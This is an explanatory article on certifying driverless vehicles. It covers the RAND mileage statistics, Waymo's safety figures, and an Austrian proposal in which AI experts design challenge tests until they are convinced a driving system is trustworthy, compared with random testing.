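# Certifying self-driving systems by expert challenge: who the challengers are and when they may declare a system trustworthy

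## Why a driving system cannot be proved safe just by driving it

To certify a self-driving vehicle, someone examines it and then takes responsibility for saying that it may use public roads with nobody at the wheel. The hard part is examining the driving system, which is the hardware and software that do all the driving. Engineers have tested brakes and seat belts for decades, but the driving system is newer, and much of it consists of programs that engineers trained on examples instead of writing rule by rule.

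*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into layers. Localisation works out where the vehicle is on a detailed map. Perception picks out cars, cyclists and pedestrians and predicts where they will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, acceleration and braking. Other layers communicate with people and watch for faults. The first three layers rely heavily on machine learning, and control relies on it less. Errors pass from one layer to the next, so if perception misses a child at the kerb, planning may choose a path through the spot where the child is about to step.

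A driving system also has an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Nessler, Fischer and colleagues give an example of a small domain in *Admission Certification for Digital Pilots in Public Traffic*, an Austrian proposal for letting driverless vehicles onto the road once experts have tested and vouched for them. Their example is a shuttle that runs back and forth on one route between a few villages and the nearest public transport hub, so it never has to merge onto a motorway or drive through Vienna. Nessler and colleagues suggest that the authorities could simplify the shuttle's task further with special road markings, signs or even traffic laws along the route. Even with these changes, it will encounter tractors, dogs, low sun and schoolchildren.

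### Three successes and a failure

With ordinary software, an engineer writes code to meet a requirement and a tester checks that it does. In the 2016 IEEE Spectrum article *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, the computer scientist Philip Koopman explained that this process fails with machine learning because nobody knows how to write the requirements. For example, no one can specify in code what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers instead show a program many labelled pictures, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so anyone who inspects it afterwards finds only those numbers.

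Koopman gives the example of a car that learns to avoid pedestrians from people in orange safety shirts. It may have learned to recognise arms and legs, or it may have learned to recognise orange. Suppose the village shuttle has learned to recognise bright clothing instead of people. It brakes for three people in bright jackets, and then a fourth person steps out in a grey coat. A human observer would see four instances of the same situation, but the fourth is a different case for the shuttle's model, so the first three successes don't show whether the shuttle will brake.

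Google researchers found that a network they had trained to identify dumbbells could do so only when an arm was attached, and work from 2013 showed that changing pixels too slightly for people to notice could stop an algorithm from recognising a school bus. Perception has improved a great deal since then, but an examiner can still generalise from a passed test to a similar case only if the system treats the two alike, and no written rule guarantees that it will.

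### Who decides

There are three usual routes to approval. In certification, a body independent of the maker checks a product against stated requirements and issues a certificate, often for a limited term. TÜV Austria, which took part in the Austrian proposal, does this kind of work. In type approval, the European route for cars, a public authority examines a design and permits the sale of every vehicle that conforms to it. In self-certification, the American route, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and answers for the declaration if it is false. Those standards were written for cars with human drivers. They do not address driving systems, according to Fraade-Blanar in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, so meeting them is little evidence of how well a car drives itself.

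Whichever route a country takes, somebody needs evidence that the system is safe. The obvious way to get it is to drive the vehicle on the road, with a human ready to take over, and count what goes wrong.

### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock worked out what it would take to prove a system safe by driving it, using human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The failure rate per mile is therefore 0.0000000109. The reliability R, the chance of driving a mile without a death, is 1 minus that rate, or 0.9999999891.

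A system with exactly this reliability has a chance of Rⁿ (R multiplied by itself n times) of driving n miles without a death. While n is small, Rⁿ is close to 1, and a clean record is worth almost nothing, because a system no better than the benchmark would very probably have one too. The record starts to count when n is so large that such a system would rarely have managed it. If C is the confidence an examiner wants, the condition is Rⁿ = 1 − C, and solving it for n gives the number of failure-free miles:

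n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles. As a rule of thumb, the failure-free distance needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the failure rate. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single village shuttle covering 150 miles a day would need about 5,000 years.

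This figure is the minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. If there is one death, Kalra and Paddock's more general formula requires roughly 435 million miles. Even a run with no deaths only supports the claim that the system's death rate is no higher than the human rate, without establishing what the system's rate is.

To estimate the death rate itself, an examiner has to observe enough deaths to limit the effect of chance. An estimate within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for that level of confidence. At the human rate, the imaginary fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years, and 96 people would die, before the examiner had that estimate.

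Less severe events are far more frequent, so the distances required are shorter. These are Kalra and Paddock's results in miles, all at 95% confidence. The distances in the last row also give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
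|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row depends strongly on how much safer the system is than human drivers. If its death rate were only 5% lower than theirs, the figure would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

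### What the fleets have reached

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's total in March was 220.6 million, so the fleet was adding about 51 million miles a quarter. In late October, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, said the total had passed 300 million, according to a Chinese news item, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

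In distance alone, one company has passed every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, as well as the 275 million miles for deaths. At its mid-2026 pace, it would need about 42 more years to reach 8.8 billion miles. A growing fleet would get there sooner, but no maker could wait to reach that distance before asking for approval.

Whether the 275 million miles count as failure-free depends on what counts as a failure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports, citing police, that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and that he was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. By that account, the other car started the crash. But the human benchmark of 1.09 includes every death on the road, whoever caused it, so an examiner who leaves this one out is counting Waymo's deaths by a different rule.

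The record on lesser harms is strong. In its own analysis, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. The analysis counts deaths and serious injuries together, so it gives no separate death rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, provides outside support. Its study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

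The same study suggests that a system's safety in one operating domain may not carry over to another. It covered four cities, and in one of them, Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) noted. Waymo's own later figures for Austin show no such reversal, but they cover injuries and airbag deployments, and a longer period. The human benchmark also varies by place. Kalra and Paddock's national figure is equivalent to 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, whereas Waymo uses a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for the city streets where it operates. The two numbers count somewhat different things, and Waymo's includes a correction for unreported crashes, but a fivefold gap is enough to change the verdict on a system. Waymo's actual rate of 0.67 is far below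 its own benchmark but only slightly below the national figure.

The village shuttle is a different system from Waymo's and drives on different roads, so Waymo's miles don't count as evidence that it is safe. Kalra and Paddock's figures apply to vehicles that can drive anywhere a human can, and they point out that a more limited system needs its own benchmark. A few kilometres of country road have probably had too few deaths to provide one.

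Particular weaknesses are also hard to detect from mileage. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. By then the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles. A system can have a low average rate of harm and still handle a situation badly, if the situation is rare or the cars have been lucky in it.

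### New software and simulated roads

Correcting a fault of that kind usually means changing the software, which undermines the evidence already gathered. The R in the formula applies to one version of one system, and Nessler and colleagues note that the statistics are valid only as long as the software stays the same throughout the test. A retrained network may handle closed ramps better and something else worse, and nobody can find the difference by inspecting its internal numbers. An engineer who has adjusted one braking threshold can reasonably argue that most of the old miles still count, but that is an engineering argument, and the formula has no term for it. Applied strictly, the formula would require Waymo to freeze its software, including any known faults, for about sixteen months at the mid-2026 pace to collect 275 million miles on a single version.

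Simulation avoids much of this difficulty. Nessler and colleagues want to keep the RAND statistics but apply them to virtual driving, where it is easy to leave the software unchanged for the length of a test. They would also concentrate on critical encounters and rare cases, which they expect to cut simulation time by some orders of magnitude.

The drawback of simulation is the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and on the road. Simulated scenes differ from real ones in their look and their physics, and models trained only on virtual data usually run into serious trouble in practice. A simulator might render the wet road outside the village school without the glare that blinds a real camera at dusk. Ten thousand faultless simulated runs past that school would then not show that the system can handle the glare on the real road.

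One way engineers try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality is domain randomisation. During training, they randomly vary the number, shape, position, texture and lighting of simulated objects, in the hope that the system will treat the real world as one more variation. Nessler and colleagues note that this has so far been used mainly for basic object recognition, which is only a part of driving. Test tracks also differ from real roads. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a maker could tune a system to react to the standard dummies used in official tests and still have it miss pedestrians who dress or look different. Koopman wrote in IEEE Spectrum that a company that had simulated 10 billion miles without a problem would still have to explain why the situations it left out would not come up very often.

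Each of these remedies depends on someone's judgement about whether a simulated road is close enough to the real one, or whether old miles still apply to new software. Nessler and colleagues leave the first question to an expert audit in each case. Kalra and Paddock had already concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", and doubted that even the alternatives would remove all uncertainty before the public starts to ride. It remains to be seen whether people who know how such systems fail, and who look for weaknesses in this one, can provide the assurance that test mileage cannot.

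## The proposal: AI scientists who test until they are convinced

Nessler and colleagues would give this job to AI experts, meaning scientists who know the current state of the field. They call the driving system a digital pilot, and the experts have a duty to "intentionally challenge the pilot under test with specific tests until those experts are convinced" that it is trustworthy.

A challenge test is a test that someone designs because they suspect the system may fail it. For example, an expert who learns that the maker of the village shuttle recorded nearly all its training pictures in summer might stage a scene with a child in a white coat in front of a snowbank. In a random test, the tester draws situations at random from a defined distribution of those the system will meet in use, so this scene comes up only as often as it would on the route. A person who designs challenge tests is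 a challenger, and the challengers who together decide whether a system is trustworthy are a panel. Nessler and colleagues call challengers "experts" or "auditors".

The proposal dates from 2022. *Dr. Jorge Martinez-Gil*, a staff page at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg (SCCH) for one of the eleven authors, lists it under AI4AD, a workshop on AI for autonomous driving at that year's IJCAI, an international AI conference. The workshop's call for papers, *2nd Workshop on AI for Autonomous Driving at IJCAI 2022* (2022), limited papers to eight pages, which may be why much of the procedure is only sketched. The authors came from SCCH, Johannes Kepler University Linz, the companies RISC Software and DigiTrans, and TÜV Austria. The State of Upper Austria and two federal ministries helped fund the research. Three of the authors worked for TÜV Austria, which had a commercial interest in the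 idea because the paper recommends a certification process run with a body "such as the TÜV".

The argument for the proposal is partly economic. A shuttle between villages loses its economic value if it needs a safety driver on board. Nessler and colleagues argued that governments had given manufacturers no clear route to approval for shuttles without safety drivers, so nobody was developing them. They made the same argument about a farm vehicle that can drive itself to the field but has to use a few kilometres of public road to get there. A certificate for one narrow use would give investors a goal.

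They also estimated that automated vehicles could save Austria about €7.2 billion a year. They took €9.7 billion as the annual cost of crashes, attributed 94% of crashes to human error, and assumed that certified systems would cause 80% fewer crashes than people do. Multiplying 94% by 80% gives a reduction of about 75%. But the 80% is what they expect from "strict enough" admission criteria, which they do not specify. The total also depends on certified systems doing all the driving in Austria, and a few shuttles and tractors on fixed routes would save very little of it.

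### Seven dimensions and six methods

The experts judge each driving system on seven dimensions of trustworthiness: security, functional correctness, traceability, explainability, accountability, impartiality and data governance. Nessler and colleagues adapted these from the work of a European Commission expert group. Functional correctness, which is whether the system drives as it should, matters most in the tests. Traceability and accountability depend on good records, because an auditor must be able to find out how the maker trained the system and which piece of information led to a particular manoeuvre. Nessler and colleagues leave other matters, such as accessibility and environmental effects, to general regulation.

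They list six methods for examining a system:

- Scenario-based testing runs the system through simulated situations such as turns and lane changes, and varies them to push it to its limits.
- Extended scenario-based testing adds tools such as root-cause analysis and the automatic generation of new scenarios.
- Formal verification uses a mathematical model to prove that a component cannot reach an unsafe state, or to find that state if it exists.
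- Rule-based verification compares the driving with traffic law, which someone has first translated into rules that a computer can apply.
- Explainable AI tools help people understand why a trained model produced a particular output.
- Adversarial methods use hostile inputs to make a model fail.

No single method is enough. Formal and rule-based methods, for instance, work on components but cannot cover a whole driving system alone. The experts therefore direct all six methods, adapt them to each system and do their best to find its weaknesses. They do this within a sequence of five steps, which Nessler and colleagues compare to quality gates.

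### Simulation and the test track

The first gate is simulation, which is cheap and destroys nothing. A computer generates the scenarios at random during the test, so a maker cannot train the system on them in advance. It draws them from a distribution that the testers build from sets of scenarios, including critical situations taken from recordings of real traffic. For the shuttle, these might include a tractor pulling out of a farmyard, a dog off its lead and a cyclist riding out of low sun.

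Nessler and colleagues think nearly exhaustive testing might be possible for a very limited use. Suppose the testers describe the shuttle's route by 20 places, 10 kinds of road user, 8 kinds of weather and 5 kinds of light. A simulator could run all 8,000 combinations. But each combination covers any number of coats, walking speeds and angles of approach, so even on a short route, testers can run every scenario on their list and still miss things that can happen. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet verify that a test catalogue contains every scenario needed for safe operation, although they expect a narrow use to make the problem much easier.

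In the simulated tests, a crash counts as a failure only if the driving system is legally to blame. If a car overtakes on a blind bend and hits the shuttle head-on, the shuttle still passes the test. Nessler and colleagues point out that even a good driver cannot avoid every accident. They also want the system to drive fluidly, which an overly strict reading of the traffic rules would prevent.

The rule is reasonable for a crash that nobody in the shuttle's position could have avoided. It is harder to defend when the shuttle has the right of way and doesn't brake, even though it has time to. A careful human driver would have prevented that crash, but the system may still pass because the other driver broke the law. Nessler and colleagues say only that the way a system avoids accidents gives "interesting insights" into its trustworthiness. The experts may therefore take the missed braking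 into account, but they have no guidance on how much weight to give it.

The rule also doesn't match Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark, which counts every death, regardless of fault. If the testers leave blameless crashes out of the system's record, it will look safer than it is. A fair comparison would need the rate of deaths for which human drivers are at fault.

Nessler and colleagues want software to decide automatically who is to blame, and they cite earlier work that turns traffic laws into formal rules with an order of priority. They describe their own version as a refinement still to be developed. In one place they require the system to emerge "unambiguously" as the innocent party, but in another they fail it only if it is found guilty. These two standards lead to different results if a court divides the blame, for example between the shuttle and a speeding motorcyclist.

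Nessler and colleagues consider a system that passes this test proven to function correctly, provided that the simulation is valid. They leave it to lawmakers to set the performance target, which determines the length of the test.

At the second gate, the system drives on a closed track. The testers use the track to check the simulation, by staging scenarios that the system has already met there and seeing whether it reacts the same way. A track can host only a few scenarios, so these tests cannot represent everything the shuttle will meet.

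Suppose the shuttle stops three metres short of a child-sized dummy in simulation and one metre short on the track. It avoids the dummy both times, but the simulator may overestimate the grip of the tyres, or the real camera may see the dummy later than the simulated one does. Under the proposal, any such deviation is a concern that the experts discuss at the next gate. It does not automatically lead to rejection, because the experts have to decide which differences matter. If the two results agree, that supports the simulation for the situations tested on the track, but it is much weaker evidence for situations nobody staged there, such as low sun on a wet road.

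### The first expert audit

The third gate is the first expert audit, which Nessler and colleagues call pre-certification. The experts study the system's modules and inner workings, then decide whether its design and training have made it robust and whether the simulated results are valid for the real road. The shuttle may enter public traffic, under supervision, only if they are satisfied. The experts also choose the distribution of scenarios for the field tests that follow.

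This gate depends more on judgement than the two before it. An expert who examines the shuttle might find that its training pictures contain few people in dark clothes, or that the maker tuned its braking only on dry roads. Either finding would justify a challenge test. For the first, the expert could send the system back to the simulator or the track to face a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. The work that Nessler and colleagues describe in their closing clause seems to belong at this gate. But in their account of the five gates, they don't say when the experts should design these tests, how many they should run, or whether a system that fails one has failed the gate.

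This gate also includes a conventional audit, in which auditors work through a catalogue of questions. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presents such a catalogue for TÜV Austria and the university in Linz. The catalogue has about 200 requirements under three headings: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data protection. Four of the paper's eight authors, including Nessler, later worked on the driving proposal.

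Winter and colleagues argue that certification is possible because a machine-learning model is a "white box". Anyone with full access can trace each of its calculations, and the same input always gives the same output. They accept that the number of operations makes the whole process very difficult or even impossible for a person to understand. Their auditors therefore concentrate on the data and algorithms that produced the trained model rather than trying to interpret the model.

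This kind of inspection can catch serious mistakes. Winter and colleagues mention a competition to classify marine animals from sound recordings, in which one team reached almost 100% accuracy using only the length, time stamps and order of the audio files. Its model had learned nothing useful about animal sounds. A similar problem could arise with the shuttle if its maker split neighbouring frames from one video between the training and test data. The system would score well because the test pictures were almost identical to pictures it was trained on. An auditor could discover this by asking how the maker had divided the data, without understanding any of the numbers in the network.

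But the 2021 catalogue could not yet be used to certify a driverless shuttle. Winter and colleagues sort applications into four levels of criticality, and the catalogue goes only as far as level 2, where any injury is limited and temporary. A shuttle can kill someone, so it belongs at level 3 or above. The catalogue also assumes that the data a system meets in use will resemble its training data, and Winter and colleagues name automated driving as an application where this may not hold. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, so it would not cover a driving system trained that way.

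A few requirements for the higher levels were already in place. From level 3, an independent third party must supervise the field test, and people must be able to interpret to some degree how the model gets from input to output. Winter and colleagues said that much of the rest would need extensive research and practical experience. The driving proposal, made a year later, relied on scientists' judgement for a kind of system the checklist did not yet cover.

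The catalogue also relied heavily on judgement. Winter and colleagues write that trust in auditors' competence and experience is crucial to most certification. They publish the requirements, but the auditors' instructions stay confidential, so an outsider can see what a maker must show without seeing everything the auditor looks for.

### From the village road to the certificate

At the fourth gate, the shuttle drives its real route. The testers expose it to randomly selected scenarios and conditions and record both what happens inside the system and what it does on the road. A safety driver watches throughout and can take over at any moment. If the vehicle has no room for a person, someone supervises it closely by remote control.

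Nessler and colleagues say that field tests are too short to prove a system safe. Suppose the shuttle covers 150 miles a day for 60 days, or 9,000 miles. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A system with the same rate would have a 98% chance of finishing the test without a crash, and one with ten times that rate would still have an 84% chance. The experts therefore learn almost nothing about the crash rate from two months without a crash, unless the system is very bad.

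A failure carries far more weight, since one failure, or one critical deviation from the expected behaviour, could lead to rejection. Rejection isn't certain, because Nessler and colleagues call the definition of a failure "highly non-trivial" and leave it to the final audit. Suppose the safety driver brakes because a boy on a scooter is coming towards the road. The shuttle might have braked half a second later, or it might not have detected him. The experts can inspect its logs and replay the scene in simulation, but the field test is partly meant to check whether the simulation is accurate.

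At the fifth gate, the experts compare the field results with the simulated behaviour and with what they expected at the first audit. This comparison lets them learn more from a short field test. If they predicted that the shuttle would slow to 15 km/h outside the school at dusk, but it regularly drove past at 25, they know that they misunderstood the system, even if nobody was hurt. Every trip past the school can reveal such an error, whereas crashes are too rare to teach them much. The comparison works best if the experts write down their predictions before the field test, which the proposal does not require.

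If the results confirm the experts' expectations, the evaluation is complete and the system can receive its certificate. By signing off, the experts take responsibility for saying that the system may be used. They base this decision on their judgment that the reality gap is "sufficiently closed", but Nessler and colleagues give no measure of what is sufficient. National and local laws would also have to authorise the procedure before a certified shuttle could run on the road without a safety driver.

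The certificate would expire after a set period. Nessler and colleagues, following Winter and colleagues, suggest three years as an example. Under the 2021 catalogue, auditors return every year and after any major change. The maker may not alter the certified model, and even a small update requires a follow-up audit, though usually a shorter one. If the maker improved how the shuttle handles low sun in the fourth month, the experts would have to examine it again. This ties the certificate to the software the experts examined, but it also makes frequent improvements expensive.

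### Developments since 2022

Apparently no one has published an account of a vehicle going through all five gates. TÜV Austria and its academic partners continued to work on certification in general. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticised the European Union's draft AI Act and argued that random tests should be the core of any assessment, a different emphasis from the previous year's challenge clause.

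*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) reviews the 2021 catalogue alongside other certification schemes. It describes the catalogue's initial focus as low-risk supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. This description applies to the published paper and does not show whether TÜV Austria has since extended its internal version to systems whose failures can kill people.

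Services much like the village shuttle have reached the road in Switzerland. An automated PostBus project is filling gaps in rural public transport in the east of the country, according to *Between a breakthrough and key security issues*, a page from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). In another pilot, in the Furttal valley near Zurich, the operators planned to carry passengers without a driver before the end of 2026. So the demand that Nessler and colleagues described was real, though developers in Switzerland did not wait for the Austrian procedure.

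### Gaps in the procedure

An authority that wanted to use the proposal for a shuttle next year would have to settle several matters first:

- Nessler and colleagues refer to a team of auditors but do not give its size. Two people could examine the shuttle, or twenty.
- They require knowledge of the state of the art in AI, but they do not say who selects the experts or how anyone checks that they are good at finding faults. A distinguished machine-learning researcher may know little about how tractors behave on a country road.
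- They do not say who pays the experts, or whether the payment depends in any way on the outcome.
- They set no budget of time, money or tests. If the maker's simulator is available for only a week, the panel may have to leave some of its suspicions untested.
- They have no rule for dissent. If four experts are convinced and the fifth still worries about the school crossing, it is unclear whether the shuttle passes.
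- They do not require the experts to give written reasons for their conviction. The 2021 catalogue does require a written report with positive and negative findings, and a panel could adopt that practice, but a list of findings need not explain why the remaining doubts were acceptable.
- They offer no stopping rule, the condition under which a panel ends its testing, apart from conviction itself. One panel might be convinced after 20 challenge tests without a failure and another only after 2,000. If the shuttle fails the twenty-first test and the maker repairs the fault, nothing in the proposal tells the panel whether to repeat the first 20.

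## What a challenge test shows that a random test does not, and the reverse

The Austrian procedure uses both random tests and challenge tests. Software engineers had argued about the two approaches long before driverless cars, and *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) formulated the dispute mathematically. Challenge tests are a form of what the paper calls "debug testing", which probes software for defects so that someone can remove them. Random tests are "operational testing", in which the tester runs the software on the inputs it will meet in use, with the same frequencies, and waits for failures.

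### What makes a test a challenge

Whether a test is a challenge test or a random test depends on why the tester chose the scenario. In a challenge test, the challenger picks a situation inside the operating domain where they have reason to think this particular system may fail. An expert who stages the child in front of the snowbank because they suspect the shuttle will fail there is running a challenge test. If the simulator draws the same scene at random, it is a random test, even though the shuttle's cameras receive the same picture. A failure is equally bad news in both cases, but a pass means something different, because only the random draw connects the result to how often such scenes occur on the route.

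The compilers of a standard scenario catalogue choose scenes for vehicles in general, often from records of human crashes, rather than scenes they suspect will expose a fault in the system being tested. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) warn in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* that a scene that is risky for one system may not be risky for another. Catalogues also lose their value with reuse. In their 2023 paper on functional trustworthiness, Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy that a fixed test set could serve for certification. Once a certificate depends on the set, nobody can rule out that information about it will get into the training. Challenge tests lose their value in the same way if a panel keeps reusing them, so a panel needs new variants of the test that exposed a fault to check its repair.

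Like a challenger, an attacker looks for weaknesses on purpose, but does so by manipulating what the system receives, for instance by sticking a printed pattern on a stop sign or pointing a laser at the camera. Nessler and colleagues point out that such inputs usually lie outside the distribution the system will meet in normal use, which is why random tests cannot measure the risk from them. A challenger would instead test the system in conditions such as low sun on a wet road. The same experts may try both approaches, since adversarial methods are among the six in the Austrian proposal. They should still keep the results separate, because a successful attack is little evidence of how the shuttle will perform on an ordinary winter afternoon.

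### Building a challenge test

A challenger begins with a weakness suspected from the maker's records, from experience or from the failures of other systems. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested four openly available driving systems and found that all four had trouble when switching from being cautious to going ahead. This weakness is very probably widespread. The village shuttle has to make the same switch whenever it crosses a main road.

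Next comes a scenario that would expose the weakness. Let the shuttle approach a give-way line at 5 m/s (18 km/h), 10 metres from the point where its path crosses that of a car on the main road. The car is travelling at the limit of 50 km/h. If the shuttle accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it reaches the crossing point in 1.6 seconds, during which the car covers 22 metres. If the shuttle merely keeps its speed, it takes 2 seconds, and the car covers 28 metres. Leaving aside the lengths of the vehicles, the car's starting distance determines what the test can show:

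- Under 22 metres, the shuttle cannot get across first and has to wait.
- Between 22 and 28 metres, it can get across first only if it speeds up.
- Over 28 metres, it gets across first without reacting at all, so a shuttle that had failed to detect the car would also pass.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a pass of the last kind a false acceptance. They calculate such boundaries for each system from its measured braking and acceleration, and place their tests around them. They also put a stationary vehicle beyond the junction, so the system needs room to brake after crossing. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight systems misjudged the switch from waiting to going in 47.5% to 71.5% of cases. Because the tests were concentrated around the most difficult point, these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary junctions.

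Before the run, the challenger writes down what counts as a pass. "No collision" is too weak, because the shuttle could satisfy it by never moving. A better criterion would require the shuttle to either wait behind the line or cross without forcing the car to brake, and to set off within ten seconds once the road is clear. A panel that sets the criterion after watching the run can persuade itself to accept a near miss.

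A follow-up test then changes only one condition. After a failure, this helps to find the cause. If the shuttle pulls out in front of a grey car but waits for a red one at the same distance, the fault is probably in perception. After a pass, the follow-up shows how far the result extends, which is often less far than people expect. Li and colleagues call a system rational if, as most people would assume, it copes with an easier case whenever it copes with a harder one. Five of their eight systems were not rational.

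Even starting the same manoeuvre a little later can change the result. The system that comes with the Carla simulator crossed a junction safely after starting 11 metres from the crossing point at 5 m/s. Li and colleagues then started a second test 2.7 metres further along the same run, with the speed and gap the vehicle had at that moment. This time it accelerated more gently and hit the other car. Weng and colleagues tested a simulated two-legged robot that, in one condition, stayed upright when they pushed it sideways with 20 newtons but fell over when they used 10. Follow-ups should therefore try milder conditions as well as harsher ones.

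### Tests that nobody could pass

A challenge can be so harsh that no driver could pass it. At 30 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s², the shuttle needs 10 metres to stop. If a child runs out 6 metres ahead, the shuttle will hit the child, and so would any other vehicle at the same speed with the same brakes and reaction time. If a panel rejects the shuttle for this, it makes what Li and colleagues call a false rejection.

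But whether a test is impossible can depend on when it starts. If the same test started 100 metres earlier, with a parked bus hiding the pavement, a careful driver would slow to 15 km/h beside the bus. The shuttle could stop from that speed in 3.5 metres, so the test would be passable and a failure would point to the shuttle's choice of speed. Before discarding a test, a challenger should ask whether the system could have avoided the situation.

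Programs that search for crashes automatically can generate many unfair tests. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis that attributed 151 of 192 crashes from one such program to the other vehicles. To avoid such tests, they would use only short scenarios in which the tested vehicle has to give way, everyone else obeys the traffic rules and at least one safe response exists.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used data on human drivers to decide which test cases were feasible. For a car that cuts in, they took 11,701 recorded examples and calculated how hard the following vehicle would have to brake in each test case to avoid a crash. They graded the cases from trivial to high risk by comparing this with how hard people brake, and excluded as infeasible any case that needed harder braking than any in the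 human data. This cut-off is workable, although a machine that reacts faster than a person could avoid a crash in some of the excluded cases.

Li and colleagues say that a crash should not count as a failure of the tested system if another vehicle caused it by running a stop sign, but Liu and colleagues count such crashes if the tested system could have avoided them. The system Liu and colleagues tested had the right of way in a roundabout and did not respond to aggressive drivers until they were already in its path, which led to several crashes. It would have passed under the Austrian rule on legal blame. Liu and colleagues' approach seems better suited to a shuttle that carries schoolchildren, as long as the panel has first checked that a safe response existed.

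If panels could rank tests by severity, they could skip the milder tests once a system passed a severe one. Weng and colleagues show why the obvious measures of severity don't allow this. In a simulation of motorway-style driving, they set five strategies for a lead car against a vehicle that could brake and change lanes. A strategy learned by a neural network caused unsafe outcomes most often, making it the most aggressive by that measure. Yet from one starting position, it cut in too early and the tested vehicle stopped in time, while a simpler strategy waited longer before cutting in and caused a crash.

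Under a stricter proposed definition, test A is more aggressive than test B only if every starting situation that is safe under A is also safe under B, and some situations are safe only under B. Many pairs of tests then can't be ranked, because each catches something the other misses. The definition also doesn't show when a test becomes impossible to pass, so a panel still has to work out what the vehicle could have done.

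### The argument for challenge

A random test can miss a dangerous failure that is rare in use. Suppose the shuttle can't detect a pale coat against snow, and this causes a failure once in a million trips. In 10,000 random trips, testers would have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000). They would need about 3 million trips for a 95% chance.

The next premise is that a person can suspect the cause. An expert who has noticed the lack of winter training pictures can stage the scene on the first morning. Frankl and colleagues write q for the failure rate, which is the chance that one random test hits the fault, and d for the detection rate, which is the chance that one debug test hits it. They assume that the maker repairs the fault as soon as a test reveals it. After T tests, the failure rate that remains, averaged over the possible outcomes, is:

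- q(1 − q)^T with random tests
- q(1 − d)^T with debug tests

Debug testing is therefore better whenever d is greater than q. If our expert has a one-in-ten chance of hitting the fault with each test, 20 of these tests reduce the expected failure rate to 12% of what it was, while 20 random tests barely change it.

The comparison also depends on how many tests of each kind the budget allows. When q and d are small, debug testing does better if d times the number of debug tests is greater than q times the number of random tests. Suppose staging one scene on a track takes a day, and a simulator can run 100,000 random trips in that time. Then d times 1 and q times 100,000 are both 0.1, so the methods are about equal. A faster simulator would favour random testing, unless the challenger works in the simulator too. The simulator also has to reproduce the fault. If it renders snow badly, random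 trips may never reveal the problem, however many the testers run.

The argument also assumes that finding and repairing the fault makes the shuttle noticeably safer. Frankl and colleagues show that this can be false. The shuttle might have one fault that causes a failure every 1,000 trips and another that causes one every 10 million. If a challenger finds the second fault and the maker repairs it, the overall failure rate barely changes. Five thousand random trips would have a 99.3% chance of finding the first fault. Random tests tend to find the most frequent faults first, whereas the order in which challengers find faults depends on what they think to try.

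Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that they measure a fault only by how often it causes a failure. If the common fault makes the shuttle stop needlessly at a junction and the rare one makes it run over a child, the panel was right to look for the rare one. Their model also assumes that testers notice every failure and that every repair works without creating new faults. The assumption about repairs is doubtful when the repair is retraining a network.

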